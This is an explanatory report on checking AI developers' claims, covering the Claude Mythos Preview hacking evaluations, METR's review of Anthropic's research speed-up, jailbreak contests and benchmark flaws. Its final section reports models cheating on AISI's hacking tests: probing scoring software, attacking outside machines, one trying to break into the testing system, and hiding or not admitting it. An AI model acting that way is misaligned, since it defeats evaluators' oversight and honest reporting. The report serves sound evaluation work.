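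SB 53 excuses statements that a developer made in good faith and that were reasonable in the circumstances. A developer might run a few weak tests and announce that its model gives no useful help to anyone building a biological weapon. Under the substantiation rule, the FTC could ask whether the tests were good enough to support that claim. Under SB 53, the attorney general would have to show that the claim was false or misleading, and the developer could reply that it had reasonably believed it. If the developer had instead written "our tests found no sign of such help", the statement would be true even if the tests were weak, though it might still mislead. Liability for false statements therefore gives developers more reason to word their risk reports cautiously than to test harder. SB 53 also doesn't cover most boasts about what a model can do.

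No enforcement of these provisions appears to be public. Federal policy has also turned against state AI laws. The law firm Alston & Bird describes a December 2025 executive order on federal pre-emption, in which national policy would override state rules, though an executive order can't repeal a state law by itself. In July 2026 the FTC warned in a proposed policy statement that companies risk deceiving consumers if they alter their models' outputs to comply with laws in Colorado and other states, according to Law360's *FTC Says Distorting AI Outputs To Follow State Laws Won't Fly*. That would apply the law on deception to a model's answers as well as its maker's advertising.

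Securities law has produced more cases. In March 2024 the US Securities and Exchange Commission announced settlements totaling $400,000 with two investment advisers, Delphia and Global Predictions, that had claimed to use AI in ways they did not. The same month, Evolv's shareholders brought a proposed class action alleging that false claims about its scanners had led to government investigations and a fall in the share price, as Law360 (2024) reported. The shareholders cited a document in which Evolv had told investors that its Express scanner reliably detected guns and large knives while ignoring phones and keys.

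Companies offering shares to the public for the first time face a stricter standard. Investors can sue over a material falsehood in the registration statement, the document that describes the company, without proving that the company knew it was false. US law protects many forecasts by listed companies if they come with suitable warnings, but not forecasts made in a first public offering. An AI developer going public therefore has more reason to be careful in its registration statement than in a blog post announcing a new model. These suits compensate investors for losses on their shares, so a school that bought scanners because of the same statements would recover nothing from them.

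## A capability claim tested: Claude Mythos Preview and hacking

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose model that it considered too good at hacking to release to the public. The company said that AI could now beat all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting flaws in software. Outsiders have since tested much of this, and the claim about exploiting flaws has held up better than the claim about finding them.

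### What Anthropic claimed

Finding a flaw means noticing a programming mistake that an attacker could use. Exploiting it means building something that uses the mistake, for example to take control of the computer. An attacker needs both skills, but a defender mainly needs the first, because a developer can fix a flaw without exploiting it. A working exploit is still useful to a defender as proof that the flaw is real.

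The announcement, Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), and a technical post published with it made several separate claims:

- Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious flaws unknown to the software's developers, including some in every major operating system and web browser.
- It could also exploit such flaws in all of those systems "when directed by a user to do so", in the words of the technical post, which brontosaurusrex (2026), in *Claude Mythos & Cybersecurity*, quotes.
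- It had found nearly all of them, and written many of the exploits, without human steering.
- It was a "leap" beyond earlier models.

One genuine demonstration is enough to show that a model can exploit a particular browser. Showing that Mythos Preview is a leap over earlier models requires testing those models too.

Anthropic gave three examples, all involving flaws that developers had already fixed. One was a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Another was a 16-year-old flaw in the video software FFmpeg, in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times. In the third, the model combined several flaws in Linux to take complete control of a machine.

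For many unfixed flaws, Anthropic published only a hash of the details. Once it reveals the details, anyone can compute their hash and compare it with the published one to check that Anthropic had written them by April. Wiblin, in *Have Mythos' cyber capabilities been overstated?*, calls these hashes "preregistered falsifiable claims", which is fair. However, a hash can't show that a flaw is serious, and outsiders can't check the claims until Anthropic releases the details.

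Anthropic gave the model to selected defenders under a programme called Project Glasswing, so that they could fix their software before other AI developers caught up. The eleven launch partners included Apple, Google, Microsoft and the security vendors CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, and more than 40 other organisations got access. Anthropic promised them up to $100 million in credits for using the model, and gave $4 million to open-source security groups.

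### The case against

Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, objected that Anthropic had not compared the model with existing security tools or published false positive rates. Khlaaf added that withholding the model made Anthropic look responsible while preventing experts from checking its claims.

Other critics pointed out that alarm has commercial value. In *What should we take from Anthropic’s (possibly) terrifying new report on Mythos?*, Marcus praised Anthropic's restraint but repeated a friend's remark that nobody could tell real concern from fear used as marketing. Daniel Stenberg, the lead developer of curl, a data-transfer program with more than 20 billion installations, called the announcement "an amazingly successful marketing stunt".

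AISLE, a start-up that sells AI tools for finding security flaws, reported that small, cheap models could recognise some of the flaws Anthropic had chosen to showcase.

A commercial motive is a reason to look for independent evidence, but it doesn't make the claim false. Khlaaf's objections were more specific, and Anthropic could answer them with data.

### Simulated networks with nobody defending them

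The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, evaluated Mythos Preview and published its results in April. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* describes two kinds of test. In the simpler kind, a model has to break into a small system and retrieve a hidden piece of text. Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level tasks, which no model had completed before April 2025.

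The harder kind simulates a whole attack. One simulation, "The Last Ones", is a 32-step attack on a company network that AISI estimates would take a person about 20 hours. Mythos Preview finished it in three of ten attempts and completed 22 steps on average. No model had finished it before, and the next best, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16 steps. Mythos Preview failed to finish a second simulation, "Cooling Tower", which includes industrial equipment.

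These results contradict the suspicion that only Anthropic could make the model perform. However, the test networks had no active defenders and lacked the SOCs and endpoint products that defend real companies, and the model was not penalized for setting off alarms. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks once it had access to them, but that nobody could say whether it would succeed against well-defended ones.

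### Exploiting flaws that testers supplied

Two new tests published in May measured exploitation alone, by telling the model about a known flaw and asking it to build a working exploit. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University and the security firm Bugcrowd made ExploitBench, which uses 41 flaws in the engine that runs web pages' code in Chrome and Edge. A group of universities made ExploitGym, which uses 898 flaws in that engine, Linux and other programs. The table adds AISI's simulated network and a test that Anthropic ran on Firefox:

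| | Mythos Preview | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Steps completed in "The Last Ones" (of 32) | 22 | 16 |
| ExploitBench flaws fully exploited (of 41) | 21 | 0 |
| ExploitGym flaws exploited as intended (of 898) | 157 | 15 |
| Working Firefox exploits in Anthropic's test | 181 | 2 |

*Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) gives the benchmark figures, and Wiblin gives the Firefox figures. No other model fully exploited any ExploitBench flaw using the same software set-up, though one fully exploited two with a proprietary set-up.

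The tests were not fully independent, because Cheng and colleagues work for Anthropic, which had supported the development of both benchmarks and ran the Claude models on them. But university researchers led the work on both benchmarks, a program scored ExploitBench without human judgement, and ExploitBench's makers checked Anthropic's records.

All 41 ExploitBench flaws were public, so a model might have reproduced someone else's exploit from its training data. That seems unlikely in at least one case, because Seunghyun Lee, one of the benchmark's makers, recognised the model's approach as one Lee had discussed privately with another expert and dismissed as too complex.

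On ExploitGym, the model exploited only 17% of the flaws within two hours, even with standard protections turned off. Many of the flaws may be impossible to exploit in this way. The benchmark's makers estimated that 60% to 70% were exploitable, which would put the model's success rate on those flaws at roughly 27%.

### Seven months ahead of trend

In *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, combined about fifteen hacking benchmarks into one index and drew a trend line through the scores of leading models since early 2025. Mythos Preview, released in April, was about seven months ahead of the trend, with a score expected in November. The 90% confidence interval runs from 3 to 13 months, so the lead is probably real but its size is uncertain. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead, with an interval of 1 to 5 months.

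Most of the benchmarks measure exploitation. Much of the jump came from ExploitBench, ExploitGym, AISI's simulated networks and Anthropic's own test on financial contracts written as software. Anthropic had run its own models on all of these except AISI's networks. The index is better evidence than any one benchmark, but its fifteen benchmarks are not all independent confirmations of the jump.

### Two versions of the model and tests near their limit

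At the end of April, GPT-5.5 seemed to have caught up with Mythos. Willison (2026) noted that AISI had found the two models comparable, and that anyone could already use GPT-5.5. If both points were true, the restricted release of Mythos appeared to be for show.

But AISI had tested an early version of Mythos Preview. In May it tested a newer one, which Epoch AI identifies as the version that Glasswing participants had received. According to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, the newer version finished "The Last Ones" in six of ten attempts, compared with three of ten for both GPT-5.5 and the early version. It also finished "Cooling Tower", which no model had done before, in three of ten attempts. Willison had described the April results correctly, but they came from an earlier version than the one Anthropic had released to its partners.

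Six successes against three is weak evidence that Mythos Preview was better than GPT-5.5, since two equally good models could differ by at least that much about a quarter of the time. The case rests more on the harder exploit benchmarks.

Many of the older benchmarks couldn't settle the question because both models scored close to the maximum, as many products did in the antivirus and MITRE tests. AISI's shorter tasks had this problem. Mythos Preview completed the six longest every time, and GPT-5.5 completed five of those six every time.

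The same scores could also make Mythos Preview's abilities look unlimited. AISI estimates the length of task a model can complete, measured by the time an expert would need. That length had been doubling every few months, and both new models beat the trend. But the longest task in the set takes an expert 12 hours, so when a model completes every task, the test can't distinguish a limit of 15 hours from one of 150. AISI warned that its upper estimates were very uncertain for this reason.

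Some people had also read far more into the announcement than Anthropic had claimed. In April Wiblin, who hosts a podcast for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, had described "an AI that can break into almost any computer on Earth". Wiblin later withdrew the line, partly because finding a serious flaw in a system isn't the same as breaking into it. Computers like iPhones have several layers of protection, and an attacker may need a separate flaw for each.

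### More money also finds more flaws

Epoch AI counted the serious flaws published by 21 large organisations that had worked with Mythos Preview. The count was 142% above the 2025 average in April and 262% above it in May. The rise coincided with the model's release, but the timing alone does not show that the model caused all of it.

Glasswing gave companies up to $100 million in credits as well as a new model, and many of them assigned staff to the search. An invented example shows why this matters:

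| | Old model, old budget | Old model, larger budget | Better model, larger budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spending | $1 million | $10 million | $5 million |
| Flaws found per $10,000 | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| Flaws found | 1,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 |

Someone who sees only the last row can't tell whether the model improved. In real searches the easy flaws run out, so ten times the money would find less than ten times as many flaws, but it would still be hard to tell a better model from a bigger budget. Epoch AI therefore found it unclear how much better Mythos Preview was at finding flaws for a fixed budget.

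The curl project's experience supports this caution. Stenberg (2026), in *curl up 2026 summary*, reported that the project was receiving security reports at twice the 2025 rate and that the quality of the reports was higher than ever. Mythos Preview can't explain much of this, because the project had received only one scan from it. Researchers were using other AI tools.

Anthropic has a private test in which models search real code for flaws and try to make the program crash. Epoch AI reports success rates of 76.7% for Mythos Preview and 61.5% for Claude Opus 4.8, a later and stronger model than Opus 4.6. Mythos Preview does clearly better, but the gap is much smaller than on ExploitBench, and the test also partly measures exploitation.

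### Two hundred and seventy-one flaws in Firefox

The most favourable evidence on finding flaws comes from Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser. Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered* reports that work with Opus 4.6 led to fixes for 22 security flaws in one release. An early version of Mythos Preview then found 271 flaws that Mozilla fixed two releases later. Mozilla judged the model as capable as the world's best security researchers, and also said that an elite researcher could have found all of the flaws.

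Mozilla had also improved its harness, the software that directs a model through the code and checks its findings, so the twelvefold increase doesn't measure the difference between the two models alone. Wiblin tried to separate the effects using Firefox's monthly security fixes. There were about 25 a month in 2025, about 65 a month in February and March, when Mozilla was using Opus 4.6 with the harness, and 423 in April. On these figures, the harness and the new model both made a large difference, though Mozilla may also have worked harder in April.

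Other Glasswing participants were also positive. Cloudflare, which runs internet infrastructure, found 2,000 bugs in its own systems and considered the model's false positive rate better than that of human testers. Amazon's cloud business said the model beat earlier ones. These companies had free access and a relationship with Anthropic to protect, but their engineers could check each finding, so their reports carry more weight than an ordinary customer testimonial.

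### One flaw in curl

Stenberg expected a long list when someone with access to Mythos Preview scanned curl's 178,000 lines of code. The report listed five "confirmed" security flaws. Stenberg (2026), in *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability*, describes what was left after curl's security team had checked them:

- one genuine security flaw, of low severity
- one ordinary bug
- three false positives, which described behaviour that curl's documentation already explained.

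Epoch AI counts the ordinary bug as a fourth false positive. The scan also found about twenty ordinary bugs, with hardly any mistakes. Stenberg concluded that the hype was "primarily marketing" and saw no evidence that the model was better than earlier AI tools, which had led to 200 to 300 fixes in curl over the previous eight to ten months.

Those earlier fixes had removed many of the easier flaws, so the counts can't show which tool was best. Epoch AI suggested that the earlier tools had found everything Mythos Preview would otherwise have found, but many flaws remained. *Curl Fixes a 25-Year-Old Bug in Its Largest CVE Release Yet* (Paganini, 2026) reports that curl's June release fixed 18 security flaws, one of them 25 years old, and that AISLE had found six of the 18. In October another 22 were awaiting a fix, including one of high severity (Stenberg, 2026, *Twenty-two pending curl vulnerabilities*).

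Some of these flaws may have entered the code after the scan, but it is unlikely that all of them did, so Mythos Preview probably missed several. This is evidence that it doesn't find every flaw, but one person ran a single scan, and a second attempt with different instructions might have found more.

### What the small models recognised

AISLE's founder, Stanislav Fort, gave eight small or cheap models the flawed section of code from one of Anthropic's main examples, in the operating system FreeBSD, with some explanation of what the code did. All eight detected the flaw (Fort, in *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*). Only one fully worked out the subtler OpenBSD flaw, and another labeled that code secure.

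Fort had already done the hardest part of the search by choosing which code to show the models. Fort acknowledges this but argues that a well-designed system could narrow the search the same way, so many cheap models searching everywhere might beat one expensive model.

A follow-up test exposed a problem with that plan. After a reader's challenge, AISLE gave six of the models both the flawed code and the corrected version, three times each. They flagged the flawed code in all 18 runs (100% recall), but they also flagged the corrected code in 12 of 18 (a 67% false positive rate). In a program with 10,000 sections, ten of them flawed, a tool with those rates would produce ten true alerts and about 6,700 false ones.

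The rate on ordinary code might be much lower, because a corrected section looks almost identical to the flawed one. One of the six models also made no mistakes in either direction. Still, the test shows that small models can recognise a flaw when somebody points them to it, which is a much smaller achievement than finding it. In the online discussion *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated?*, AISLE itself called these trials "toy experiments".

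AISLE's better evidence is its record on real software. AISLE says outsiders had validated more than 180 of its findings in over 30 projects, including all 12 security flaws fixed in one release of OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library. If AISLE could do this with a mixture of existing models, AI was already good at finding flaws before Mythos Preview, at least when experts designed the system around it.

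### How many of the findings were real

In May Anthropic published some of the figures that Khlaaf had asked for. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) update says the model had scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects and rated 6,202 of its findings as high or critical. Six outside security firms, or in a few cases Anthropic, had checked 1,752 of those:

| | Findings | Share |
|---|---|---|
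| Real, and high or critical | 1,094 | 62.4% |
| Real, but less severe | 493 | 28.1% |
| Not real | 165 | 9.4% |

The model's precision was therefore 90.6% if any real flaw counts and 62.4% if the severity has to be right. These figures are useful to the people who have to read its reports, but Anthropic did not explain how it chose which findings to check and gave no comparable figures for other tools. It is also unknown how many flaws the model missed in those projects.

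Bruce Schneier, a well-known security writer, called the data "fishy" in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* (2026) because developers had fixed almost none of the flaws and Anthropic wouldn't release the details. Developers had fixed 75 of the 530 serious flaws Anthropic had reported to them. Anthropic had already said that many were still within the usual 90-day period for fixes, and that some volunteer developers had asked it to slow down. Stenberg's account of a curl team struggling to keep up makes Anthropic's explanation believable. A low number of fixes reflects how fast developers can work and is little evidence of whether the flaws are real.

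Schneier also wrote that it was "just not true" that Mythos was better at finding flaws than other models. He did not provide a comparison to support this, though his claim needs one as much as Anthropic's does.

### Evidence since the general release

In June Anthropic released a model of the same class for general use, so more people could test such models. Other developers were also catching up. In July AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* described the advances of Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 as among the largest AISI had measured. It found that the best models anyone could download were four to seven months behind the leading ones, and AISI had not yet seen one match Mythos Preview.

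In May, Anthropic said it expected models at this level to become widely available within six to twelve months, but they may have arrived sooner. By the time of AISI's July tests, OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol had done better than Claude Mythos 5, the successor to Mythos Preview, according to The Decoder's *Open weight models now match frontier cyber performance*. AISI's test networks still had no defenders.

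In November curl received a much longer list from Anthropic's free scanning service for open-source projects. Anthropic hasn't said which model the service uses. Stenberg reports in *curl on OSS-Scanner* that the service sent 45 "security vulnerabilities". Curl's team confirmed five, all of low severity, and classed 36 as ordinary bugs, three as not bugs and one as completely wrong. This means 91% of the reports identified a real problem and 11% identified a security flaw, so Anthropic and a critic could cite very different figures from the same list. Curl had recently raised its standard for what counts as a vulnerability, but Stenberg still judged the reports "way too eager" to use the word.

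### Which parts of the claim held

Mythos Preview was a large advance in exploiting flaws. AISI's tests, two benchmarks led by university researchers, and Epoch AI's index all support this, and no critic has produced a result that contradicts them. Even Fort accepted that the model stood out in the most creative part of building an exploit.

Mythos Preview also found serious flaws in heavily tested software, as the fixes in Firefox, OpenBSD and Linux show. The claim that it found thousands is probably right, although the total depends on counts by Anthropic, its partners and the firms that checked the findings. The public evidence doesn't yet establish that the model could exploit every major operating system and browser. The published tests cover Linux, Firefox and the engine inside Chrome and Edge, but outsiders have had much less to examine for Windows and Apple's systems.

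How much better Mythos Preview is than Opus 4.6 at finding flaws remains unproven. A test could give both models the same unscanned code, harness and budget, then count the flaws that the software's developers accept. Nobody appears to have published such a test. How Mythos Preview would do against an alert security operations center is also unknown.

Anthropic's warning that the consequences "could be severe" was a forecast. The absence of an obvious disaster so far is weak evidence against it, just as a year without a known breach is weak evidence for a security product. *Beyond Autonomous Attacks*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, argues that criminals have so far used AI mostly to speed up familiar methods. That is a good reason for companies to keep working on stolen passwords and slow updates, but it isn't evidence about what Mythos Preview could do.

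The sceptics were wrong to treat GPT-5.5's early tie as proof that there had been no jump in capability, and to infer from AISLE's small models that anyone could do the same work cheaply. Their complaint that Anthropic had published too little to support a comparison was correct in April, and it is still correct about finding flaws.

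## Safety claims by AI developers: who tests and what they may see

Anthropic claimed that Mythos Preview was good at hacking, and testers could check this by watching it hack. Anthropic also says its models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe, which no demonstration could establish. AI developers support claims like this with long arguments that combine many tests, and outsiders often see only part of the evidence.

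### From a test score to a risk rating

The argument usually appears in a system card, the document in which a developer reports tests of a model's abilities and risks, or in a risk report covering several models. A safety case is a more formal version, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. To argue that a model is unlikely to help anyone build a biological weapon, a developer might proceed like this:

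1. It describes how the harm could happen. For example, the model might guide someone with little training through making a known virus.
2. It tests the model on parts of that job, such as spotting mistakes in laboratory instructions.
3. It compares the results with a threshold it set earlier. If the model falls well short, the developer argues that it can't help enough to matter.
4. If the model may have reached the threshold, the developer adds safeguards, such as a filter for dangerous requests, and asks people to try to get past them.
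5. It judges how much risk remains and gives it a rating, such as "low".

Step 3 relies on the model's failures, but the model may have failed only because the testers didn't get the best out of it. OpenAI avoided this problem in its July 2025 system card for ChatGPT agent by treating the model as having reached the company's "High" threshold for biology, although it had no definitive evidence that the model could help a novice cause severe harm. OpenAI then had to argue only that its safeguards worked.

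Safeguards can also fail without anyone noticing. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), an outside commentary on the company's report, notes that Anthropic overlooked a gap in one of its classifiers for eleven months. After finding the gap, Anthropic retroactively worsened its rating for known chemical and biological weapons.

The rating in step 5 is the hardest part to refute. "Low" doesn't correspond to any stated probability. One would expect a year without a catastrophe if the risk were low, but also if it were several times higher. Even a catastrophe wouldn't strictly refute the rating, because unlikely things sometimes happen. Outsiders can still judge whether the evidence supports the rating, if they can see the evidence.

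### Three thresholds for the same danger

A threshold is easier to check than a rating if it includes a number. Several developers have set one for AI that speeds up AI research, because models could then become dangerous faster than people can test them. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, sets out Anthropic's version, which the table compares with earlier documents from OpenAI and Google DeepMind:

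| | Threshold | Speed-up required |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, July 2026 | Progress twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, plausibly because of AI | 2 times |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | A new generation's worth of improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months | 5 times |
| Google DeepMind, February 2025 | AI progress "substantially accelerating from historical rates" | Not stated |

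OpenAI's figure belongs to its highest risk level, "Critical", which a model could also reach by becoming a superhuman research scientist. OpenAI had a lower level too, so the table doesn't show that it was less cautious. But if OpenAI said it was below the fivefold mark, somebody with its internal records could prove it wrong, whereas Google could always reply that a given speed-up was not "substantial".

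Anthropic's threshold is numerical, but the baseline is open to argument. Suppose a measure of its models' abilities used to rise by 10 points a year and now rises by 19, a 1.9-fold speed-up. If the fastest sustained rate in the past was actually 12 points, the speed-up is about 1.6-fold.

The threshold also applies if Anthropic only expects progress to reach that speed. This is a sensible precaution, since waiting for proof could mean acting too late, but no outsider can show that a company doesn't expect something. In early November 2026 Anthropic told prospective investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On 10 November it amended the filing to say that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress rather than on what it had observed from current models.

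### What METR could see

The most extensive outside check on Anthropic's claims about research speed comes from METR, a non-profit that tests advanced models. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) examined Anthropic's argument that two models posed a very low risk of sabotage. Anthropic showed METR both the full draft and the version with confidential passages removed. METR warned that its methods would not hold up if a developer tried to game the review. In March 2026, METR reviewed a similar report on Claude Opus 4.6, again with access to the unredacted text (METR, 2026).

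In May, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's argument that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of its staff. METR objected that the sample was small and the questions too coarse, and found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR agreed that the risk was very low, but mainly because of other evidence, including its own tests. Anthropic had not published adequate evidence for its conclusion, and the FTC's substantiation rule is meant to prevent the same fault in advertising.

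METR then got much closer to Anthropic's work, with access it called unprecedented. *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) reports that METR staff equal to about two and a half full-time people spent eleven weeks at the company, from August to October 2026. They interviewed about fifteen employees and studied data on test scores, computing power, staffing and the use of AI. According to a passage quoted in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), the data also included scores for unreleased models and forecasts for a future one.

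*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic could turn down individual requests and that METR neither asked for nor received the unreleased models themselves. Midway through, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety and making models more capable. Bot Mutiny notes that METR had not yet reached any conclusion on the subject, so this doesn't show that Anthropic was hiding a bad result. But a company that can end part of an inspection can use that power to avoid a bad result.

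METR controlled the method and conclusions of its review, but Anthropic decided what METR saw and which non-public facts METR could publish. The review was therefore more independent than Microsoft's trials of its own products but less independent than an antivirus laboratory's tests.

METR took no payment from Anthropic but accepted free use of Anthropic's models, as it has from several other developers. One member of the team had declined a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague without that conflict checked the member's work. METR acknowledged that it could lose future access if it criticised redactions. When a vendor refused to sell NSS Labs a security product, NSS Labs could buy it through another company, but reviewers cannot get Anthropic's internal records that way.

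### "Not yet by a factor of 2"

In the public version of its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic said AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version, which METR read, was less definite. According to Brinsa, Anthropic's central estimate was just below 2, and the company thought this was more likely to be too high than too low, but it added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from figures in the private report that one of the leading indicators implied a speed-up by a factor of 1.97.

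The public sentence matched Anthropic's best guess, but it was misleading because two was also Anthropic's threshold. A reader would have concluded that the company was safely below the threshold, when its own staff thought it might be over. METR said that "roughly two" would have been more informative. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the early warning threshold.

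METR's own figures, as Bot Mutiny gives them, compare progress since October 2025 with the period from March 2024 to October 2025:

| | Speed-up |
|---|---|
| Main analysis of Anthropic's benchmark index | 1.9 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Other ways of analysing the same index | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| Analysis including other developers' models | 1.4 |
| METR's overall judgement | About 2, though 1.3 or 3 would not be surprising |

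The first three rows do not show whether the true figure is above or below two. METR also relied on evidence that it could not publish. It estimated that AI was responsible for about 80% of the speed-up, but called this estimate substantially uncertain. It was more confident that faster growth in computing power was not the cause.

Cotra, who works at METR but neither took part in the project nor saw the unredacted report, argues that Anthropic has already crossed its threshold. Anthropic broadly accepts METR's conclusions, but its agreement is weaker confirmation than it sounds, because a company offering shares may benefit if investors believe its AI is speeding up its research. The same finding also invites regulation, so Anthropic's incentives are mixed.

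In informal polls, Anthropic's employees said on average that its best internal model made them about 12 times faster. METR treated this as very loose evidence. The novices in Microsoft's trial who thought they had saved 38 minutes had saved about five, so there is good reason to doubt such answers. But a figure of 12 doesn't contradict METR's figure of two. Cotra explains why:

1. Models improve through more computing power and through better methods. If computing power grows at its old rate, methods must improve perhaps two to three times as fast for overall progress to double.
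2. Finding better methods takes both researchers' work and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, tripling the output with the same computing power requires nine times as much work. Doubling it requires four times as much.
3. Faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so researchers need a still larger boost to keep the pace. Cotra's guess is about tenfold.

This relies on a very simple model of research, and Cotra calls the result very uncertain. It still shows that researchers could become far more productive without overall progress speeding up by nearly as much.

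### Why Anthropic withheld the evidence

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) opens by stating that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it did so because the details were confidential and "could accelerate other AI developers". The redacted material includes estimates of progress in methods, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts.

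On 27 November the chair of a House of Commons committee asked Anthropic about the redactions. White (2026), Anthropic's head for the UK and Ireland, replied a week later that the information was commercially sensitive and the committee could not have it. White accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work" and called it a trade-off that Anthropic was still assessing.

Anthropic's reason deserves some weight because publishing a guide to speeding up AI research might have increased the danger METR was investigating. Anthropic also let METR disclose the redactions and where they mattered, so readers know how much they are taking on trust. A vendor that shows customers only its favourable test results doesn't warn them that results are missing.

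But the need for secrecy is a better reason not to publish the evidence than not to get a second opinion on it. Anthropic could show the same evidence to another team bound by the same confidentiality rules, and that team could say whether it agreed with METR. Anthropic could also publish a hash of the redacted material now, as it did for unfixed software flaws, and release the material once it was too old to help a competitor. Either step would make the claim easier to check.

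Earlier in 2026, METR had done a broader review with fewer important gaps. The review, published as *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, covered the risk of AI agents causing harm inside the companies that develop them. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part. METR said that, apart from the omissions it had noted, no company had withheld anything important to the review's conclusions. Backlist's *METR's first Frontier Risk Report*, a repost of METR's summary, says the companies could approve which non-public evidence appeared but had no editorial control. METR also tested internal models in that review, but not in the autumn.

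Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, would accept the November redactions if that were the only way to get the review, but also thinks Congress should demand the full version. Mowshowitz's earlier post, *Anthropic Risk Report*, gave Anthropic credit for disclosing alarming things it could have kept quiet, provided that it was not leaving out the worst of them. Only an outsider with access to the full record could check whether it was.

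### Government testers and commercial ones

The UK's AISI has tested advanced models since November 2023, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*. It doesn't depend on sales and can work on dangerous subjects that a private laboratory might have to avoid. But it usually needs a developer's cooperation to test a model before release, and the British government wants good relations with AI companies.

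Government testers don't need a developer's permission to test models that anyone can download. In September 2025 the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) published tests of models from DeepSeek, a Chinese developer. When testers used a common trick for getting past safeguards, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models in the comparison. CAISI belongs to the Department of Commerce, which used the results to promote American AI. That interest doesn't make the results wrong, and other laboratories can repeat the test on the DeepSeek models because they are public.

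Gray Swan, a commercial tester, sells software for attacking AI systems and software for protecting them. A co-founder, Zico Kolter, joined OpenAI's board in 2024. The firm runs public contests in which anyone can try to make AI agents break their rules. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes one contest in which people made 1.8 million attempts against 22 agents, and more than 60,000 succeeded.

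A developer could summarise that result as 97% resistance to attack. But an attacker can keep trying, and in further tests most agents broke most of the rules within 10 to 100 attempts. If each attempt had an independent 3% chance of success, an attacker who made 100 attempts would have about a 95% chance of succeeding at least once.

A firm that sells protection stands to benefit when models look insecure, and a firm with AI developers among its customers has a reason not to embarrass them. Buyers can worry less about exaggerated insecurity, because the developer can try to reproduce a successful attack. They should be more cautious about a favourable result or a ranking, which depends on which attacks the tester chose and how hard it tried.

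### What a benchmark score measures

Test results are only as reliable as the tests, whoever runs them. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean et al., 2025) reports an expert review of about 445 benchmarks for language models. Only 16% of the studies used statistical tests to compare models. The rest often reported that one model had beaten another without checking whether the difference could be due to chance.

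A small gap between two models' safety scores can be due to luck, as it can with antivirus scores. Suppose a benchmark contains 200 dangerous requests, and Model A refuses 190 (95%) while Model B refuses 184 (92%). If the models were equally likely to refuse such requests, a gap at least this large would appear about one time in five.

Bean and colleagues also found that about half of the benchmarks didn't clearly define what they measured, such as reasoning or harmlessness. If the 200 requests mostly asked for insults and rude jokes, a model could score 95% for "harmlessness" without ever being asked about weapons. More requests of the same kind would make the score more precise, but it still wouldn't measure the danger that most people have in mind.

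Tests also become too easy. Models now get close to full marks on Anthropic's best tests of research ability, which is one reason the company had less confidence in its August rating for research automation. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, warn that these abilities are getting harder to measure in public models as well. When a developer can no longer point to low scores as evidence that a model lacks an ability, it has to rely on staff surveys and judgement, which are harder for outsiders to check.

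### Models that cheat, and models that suspect a test

AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, published in July 2026, reports that all five models AISI examined tried to cheat in its hacking tests at least some of the time. It defines cheating as using a shortcut that the task forbids or that lies outside its scope. Models searched the internet for answers, attacked machines outside the test, and probed the scoring software. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 tried to cheat in 14.1% of runs, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*.

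AISI had set up one test incorrectly, which made it impossible to solve. The model kept trying, and eventually ran code on an outside internet service to try to get into AISI's testing system. This set off a security alert but did no damage.

Asking the models what they had done did not reliably reveal cheating. They didn't consistently admit to it, and they described it as wrong less than half the time. Reading their written reasoning was not enough either. Some models cheated without mentioning it there, and others considered whether an action would be cheating and then did it anyway.

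AISI's staff read the records of its published capability tests and say that, to the best of their knowledge, no undetected cheating has affected the results. They can't know about cheating they failed to detect, just as a security operations center can't count the intrusions it missed. AISI checked its automated cheating monitor against known cases, but people had found those cases, so the check leaves out any kind of cheating that people overlook. Antivirus tests had the same defect when they used only files that some product had already flagged.

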